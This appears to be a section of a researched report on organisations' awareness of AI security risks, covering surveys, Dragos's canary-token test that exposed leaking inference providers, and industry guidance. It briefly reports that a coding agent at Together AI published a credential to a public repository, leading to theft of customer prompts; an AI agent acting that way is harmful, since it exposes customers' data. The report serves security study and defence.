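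## What organisations adopting AI know about these risks

McKinsey overlooked the flaw in Lilli for more than two years. Since 2020, researchers have studied how well other organisations understand the risks of the AI they use. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which measure knowledge poorly because a manager can tick a box about data poisoning without being able to recognise it. In 2026 the security company Dragos instead tracked what happened to text that customers send to AI services, and found leaks that the companies running those services had not noticed.

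### What practitioners knew before chatbots

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed machine-learning developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Some security staff wrongly assumed that the popular free libraries for training models already protected against attack.

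For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners which attacks worried them and whether their organisations had experienced any. Practitioners' prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how they saw the threats, and the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. Spending a security budget this way is reasonable when attacks are easy to notice, but it works less well for attacks such as model extraction, which a company may never notice.

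Both studies mostly concern organisations that trained their own models. A typical adopter in 2026 buys access to a language model and connects the model to its own files, so the adopter faces different attacks and has less control over the model.

### Security staff and executives in 2026

Security operations centres are the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from such teams at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They showed each participant five risks of using language models, including made-up answers and leaked data, and asked how likely and serious each was. They had deliberately left out attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept raising them unprompted.

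That is better evidence of knowledge than a ticked box. But the researchers accepted only people with experience of language models, and found ten of the 25 through their own contacts in the industry, so the group was probably better informed than most. Most participants valued language models for routine work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting and analysing attacks. When participants imagined handing more work to a model, they worried less about false alarms, the usual complaint in this job, than about colleagues trusting the model too much and missing a real attack.

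Executives report growing concern too. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 87 per cent of respondents named vulnerabilities related to AI as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. Data leaks also replaced attackers' growing abilities as the most common main worry about generative AI. The share of respondents who put data leaks first rose from 22 per cent in the previous year's survey to 34 per cent, while the share who put attackers' abilities first fell from 47 to 29 per cent.

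More organisations also say they act on the concern, with 64 per cent reporting a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2025. The 2026 figure combines the 40 per cent of organisations that review their tools periodically and the 24 per cent that check them once. A single check may miss a lot, since the supplier can change the model afterwards and staff can connect it to new data. The survey also relies on respondents' own descriptions, so a "process" could be anything from a week of hostile testing to a signed form.

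### Why IBM found the opposite

IBM's 2026 study of data breaches seems to contradict this. It found that 68 per cent of organisations had no AI governance policy, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. The share that required the IT department to approve AI tools fell from 45 to 38 per cent.

The two surveys measured different things. A company can test a chatbot before buying it without having a general policy on who may use AI and for what. The 63 per cent in IBM's 2025 edition also included organisations that were still writing a policy.

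A bigger difference is that IBM studies only organisations that have suffered a breach. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies have an AI policy. In one year, attackers breach 40 of these and 72 of the other 600, so 64 per cent of the breached companies have no policy. The next year, 500 of the companies have a policy. Attackers breach 25 of these and 55 of the other 500, so 69 per cent of the breached companies have no policy. A study of breached companies would make governance appear to be getting worse, even though more companies have a policy and fewer suffer a breach.

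Nobody knows whether this happened between 2025 and 2026, but the example shows that the two trends are compatible. The rise in IBM's figure may be partly chance. With about 600 organisations in each year's study, random sampling alone would produce a change of five points or more about one time in 15. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in IT approval, if IBM asked all the organisations about it. IBM also sells security products and gains when customers think their AI is badly governed.

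The Forum's figures are therefore the better guide to organisations in general, though they probably make organisations look better than they are. IBM's figures support the narrower conclusion that most organisations that suffer a breach still have no finished rules for AI.

### Tools that nobody approved

Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved, such as pasting a contract into an unapproved chatbot. The employer may not know which company received the text or how long that company will keep it. An approval rule helps only if staff follow it, and they have a reason not to if they must wait weeks for permission to use a chatbot that answers in seconds.

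IBM's 2026 figure for shadow AI is 43 per cent, but accounts of the study disagree about whether this is a share of all 602 breached organisations (about 259) or only of the roughly 120 whose AI models or applications attackers had targeted (about 52). In 2025 IBM reported that 20 per cent of breached organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. The two figures would show that the problem doubled in a year only if they have the same base and measure the same thing.

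Employers' figures on unapproved tools leave out the ones they never discovered. A company that looks for such tools may therefore report more of them than one that doesn't, even if its staff use fewer.

### Two million prompts with bait

From July to November 2026, Dragos, a company that specialises in protecting industrial systems, tested what happens to prompts after they leave a customer's computer. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, led a team that sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links that appeared nowhere else and login credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys opened an empty account that Dragos was monitoring.

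Security staff call such bait a canary token. Nobody could guess the links or keys, so if somebody used one, they or their software must have got it from the prompt that contained it. Each prompt had its own bait, so Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked, and when and to which service it had sent that prompt.

The results appeared on 19 November. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported three break-ins at companies that run models for others. Moore also reported that prompts had been stolen and that some services ignored customers' privacy settings. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short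 periods in late October, and these requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours, the attackers used some of the keys, searched the account for more credentials and tried to add their own users.

A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about 0.01 per cent, but this is not an estimate of how often prompts leak. The same machines handled real requests alongside the bait, so everything that customers sent through that company during those periods probably leaked, while customers of other companies may not have been affected.

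Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that resellers on a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts without breaking in, using the marketplace's ordinary logging tools. Some prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies ended up with Chinese companies.

Many of the prompts had passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account and sends each request to a company that runs the chosen model. On 22 November OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three of these companies. It had also removed the label "Zero Data Retention" from 125 of the connections it offers, in some cases only as a precaution. The label is meant to show that a company does not routinely store prompts after answering them. The findings showed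 no breach of OpenRouter itself.

### What the bait can prove

A used key proves that a prompt leaked, but it does not show who used the key or where along the route they got it. A request may pass from an application to OpenRouter, then to a company that rents servers, and finally to the model's developer. Dragos knew where each prompt entered this chain, but the team had to compare different routes to find out where it had leaked.

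One such comparison involved MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, links that Dragos sent through several services were opened two to three days later from an internet connection in Singapore. This happened only when a service forwarded the request to MiniMax's own cloud, and never when another company ran MiniMax's models on its own machines. The model was the same in both cases, so the cause had to be at MiniMax or beyond it.

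The comparison doesn't reveal the motive. MiniMax said that its security system had collected links from messages and opened some automatically to check for threats. It said it had since stopped doing this and deleted the links, and had found no evidence that conversations reached outsiders. Companies do scan links this way, so the explanation is plausible for the visits from Singapore. It is less plausible for another link, which appeared weeks later in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. MiniMax's statement did not address that link or someone's later attempts to download private code mentioned in the requests. Dragos also detected unusual activity from the Moscow region but could not establish that anyone had opened the links from Russia.

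Opening a link is weaker evidence of theft than using a key. A security scanner might open a link, but there is no reason for it to log in to a stranger's cloud account and add users.

The bait also can't show that a service is safe. Someone who reads a prompt without opening the link or using the key sets off no alarm, so Dragos could have missed many careful readers. A thief who wants only a customer's source code or business plans might well ignore the key.

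Several companies have since explained what went wrong. At Together AI, a coding agent put a credential into a public code repository, and someone used it to download samples of customers' prompts that the company had saved for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples included five of Dragos's decoy credentials. Phala said that an attacker had taken over one of its servers. Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to MiniMax for more than five months, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*.

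ENTER.CO names these as the three companies that OpenRouter dropped, but OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Novita describes a mistake rather than a break-in, so the three companies OpenRouter dropped may not be the three that attackers broke into.

### Separate teams and misleading comparisons

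One common explanation for poor understanding is that the people who build or buy models are not the people who secure them. IBM found that only 19 per cent of the organisations in its study coordinated AI governance with security. This is weak evidence that the separation causes poor understanding, because IBM studied only organisations that had had a breach, and others may coordinate just as rarely. The interviews by Thurner and colleagues also suggest that security staff can know about prompt injection without working in a model-building team. The separation may matter more for how an organisation acts on this knowledge. A security analyst who understands prompt injection can't limit an assistant's access to company files if another department has already bought and connected the assistant.

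Familiar comparisons can also mislead security experts. David C gave the example of people confusing prompt injection with SQL injection, though no survey has measured how common that mistake is. The security staff in the Microsoft interviews who trusted popular libraries seem to have made a similar mistake. A model built with a well-tested library can still misclassify an object because someone has put a sticker on it.

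Customers can make the same kind of mistake about "Zero Data Retention". In Moore's words, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", but the name suggests that the protection follows the prompt wherever it goes. A company further along the route may never have agreed to the flag, and an attacker inside a server will ignore it.

Scepticism about researchers' claims probably also plays a part. The newsletter post *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, written by someone who tests AI systems by attacking them, describes people who think AI threats exist only in testers' imaginations. They have some reason to be sceptical, since laboratory tests often give the attacker more access than a real attacker would have. But few of the incidents from 2026 depended on such access. The man in the OALABS case was an amateur, and the thieves who took Dragos's keys did not need to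 know how a model works.

### Each company relies on the next

One participant in the Microsoft interviews said their organisation bought machine learning as a service and expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. But RUSI, a defence think tank in London, notes in a commentary that suppliers reasonably describe themselves as one link in a longer chain, while customers may lack the contractual power or technical information to check what happens further up. As a result, RUSI argues, people often trust without verifying.

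Atlas Cloud, an American company that offers access to MiniMax's models, chose MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that its customers' data would not be processed in China. But it could not see what MiniMax did with requests once they arrived. It has since stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers of three models to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

The problem is more serious where AI controls machinery. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey about industrial plants by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Thirty-seven per cent of organisations had deployed or were trialling AI to automate or optimise their plants. Of the AI systems in operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26 per cent,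 the organisation did not know whether the AI could do this.

An attacker who took over such a connection could, for example, set a boiler's target temperature higher than the boiler can safely withstand. The AI platform, the cloud host and the maker of the control equipment each know their own part, but none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands. This is the clearest evidence that divided responsibility is a cause, because someone could establish this basic fact about the plant by tracing the connections. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends that plants check each value from an AI system against the limits of the equipment, as they already do with values that operators type in.

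### Missing records

Organisations are unlikely to learn from attacks they don't detect. The three companies in the Dragos study did not notice their break-ins, in one case possibly for months, although their business was running AI models for customers. In the SANS survey, only 18 per cent of respondents were very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an attack that used AI.

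Default settings are part of the reason organisations can miss misuse of their AI accounts. In 2024 the security firm Permiso investigated thefts of AWS credentials that criminals had used to run language models at the owners' expense. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that AWS did not record prompts and answers unless a customer switched this on. None of the victims had, so they could not see what the criminals were doing with the models. Permiso then published a key of its own as bait, with full recording switched on. Criminals found it within minutes and used it for more than 75,000 requests in two days. Nearly all were for sexual role-play, some of it about the abuse of children.

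A log of prompts helps an investigator reconstruct an attack, but it also gives a thief more to steal. Together AI lost prompts because it had saved them, and the marketplace resellers could read customers' prompts because they had logging tools. A customer who asks for zero retention reduces that danger but gives up some of the evidence that would show a leak. The bait avoids this trade-off because Dragos could use it to detect a leak even if the service kept no records.

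### Early benefits and late costs

A company can see within weeks that an AI assistant saves its staff time, while a breach may come years later or never, and much of the damage may fall on others. The participants in Thurner and colleagues' interviews were strongly willing to adopt language models despite their concerns, and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. The World Economic Forum also says demand for new AI features often outpaces security.

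Price also influences which AI models organisations use. Cybernews quotes Dragos as warning customers that if they do not make a decision about where their prompts go, "the lowest price will make it for you". The three most widely used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and Reuters attributes the appeal of Chinese models to low prices and growing ability. Customers can compare prices more easily than they can compare how carefully each company protects its servers.

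These are mostly people's accounts of their own motives, which may include excuses. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, for instance by checking whether managers who must pay for a breach from their own budgets adopt AI more slowly. The explanation is still more persuasive than the idea that adopters haven't heard of the risks, because it accounts for why people who could name prompt injection without being asked about it were adopting AI anyway.

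### Knowing the risk and taking it

Many organisations may understand the risk and have decided that the benefits are larger. Suppose an AI assistant saves a company $400,000 a year but could lead to a prompt-injection incident costing $5.89 million, the average in IBM's study. The company should accept the risk if the chance of such an incident is 2 per cent a year, which gives an expected annual loss of about $118,000, but not if the chance is 10 per cent, which gives an expected annual loss of $589,000.

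Companies treat most risks this way, and they will rightly overrule security staff who demand perfect safety. But the decision depends on a probability that no one has measured well, and on costs that IBM calculated from organisations that knew they had suffered a breach. A company that leaves its customers exposed may also be accepting a risk on their behalf.

Accepting a risk also requires knowing what it is. A plant operator who doesn't know whether an AI system can adjust a boiler has not accepted that risk, even if a manager signed a form. The operator would first have to trace the system's connections and conclude, for example, that it may adjust the boiler within fixed limits. The interviewed security staff come closest to informed acceptance. The industrial organisations that were unsure about their AI systems fall short of it, as do customers who believed that a privacy setting covered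 every company handling their prompts.

### Guidance without a measured effect

Organisations adopting AI have official advice on securing it. In January 2025 the British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which is voluntary and sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification based on the code that April (TS 104 223), and later a European standard (EN 304 223).

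The code divides duties between developers, who build a model or system, and system operators, who use one in their own organisation. A company that buys an assistant and connects it to its files is an operator. It should train staff in AI security, keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess the threats to them, and record what users and the system do. If a developer finds a threat that it cannot resolve, it must tell the operators, who must inform their users. This requirement addresses companies' habit of relying on the next company in the chain more directly than general advice to be careful does, but it works only if the developer knows about the problem. The three companies in the Dragos study had not detected the break-ins, so they could not have warned anyone about them.

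Other bodies have also published advice. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, covers data, models, applications and infrastructure in turn. A small company may struggle to find the right document. In a report on AI supply chains, the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at Oxford University called for consolidating existing guidance into material that organisations can use in daily work, and for incentives to behave securely.

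Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether organisations that follow the British code or the ETSI standard suffer fewer incidents. The Forum's figure for assessing AI tools rose in the year after the code came out, but the code may not be the reason, since the respondents come from all over the world and the same year brought EchoLeak and heavy press coverage of AI attacks. A better test would be to plant bait in the systems of organisations that follow the standard and of similar ones that do not, then count the leaks. OpenRouter is already adapting Dragos's method to continually test the companies it sends requests to, and those that lost the "Zero Data Retention" label must pass a check to get it back.
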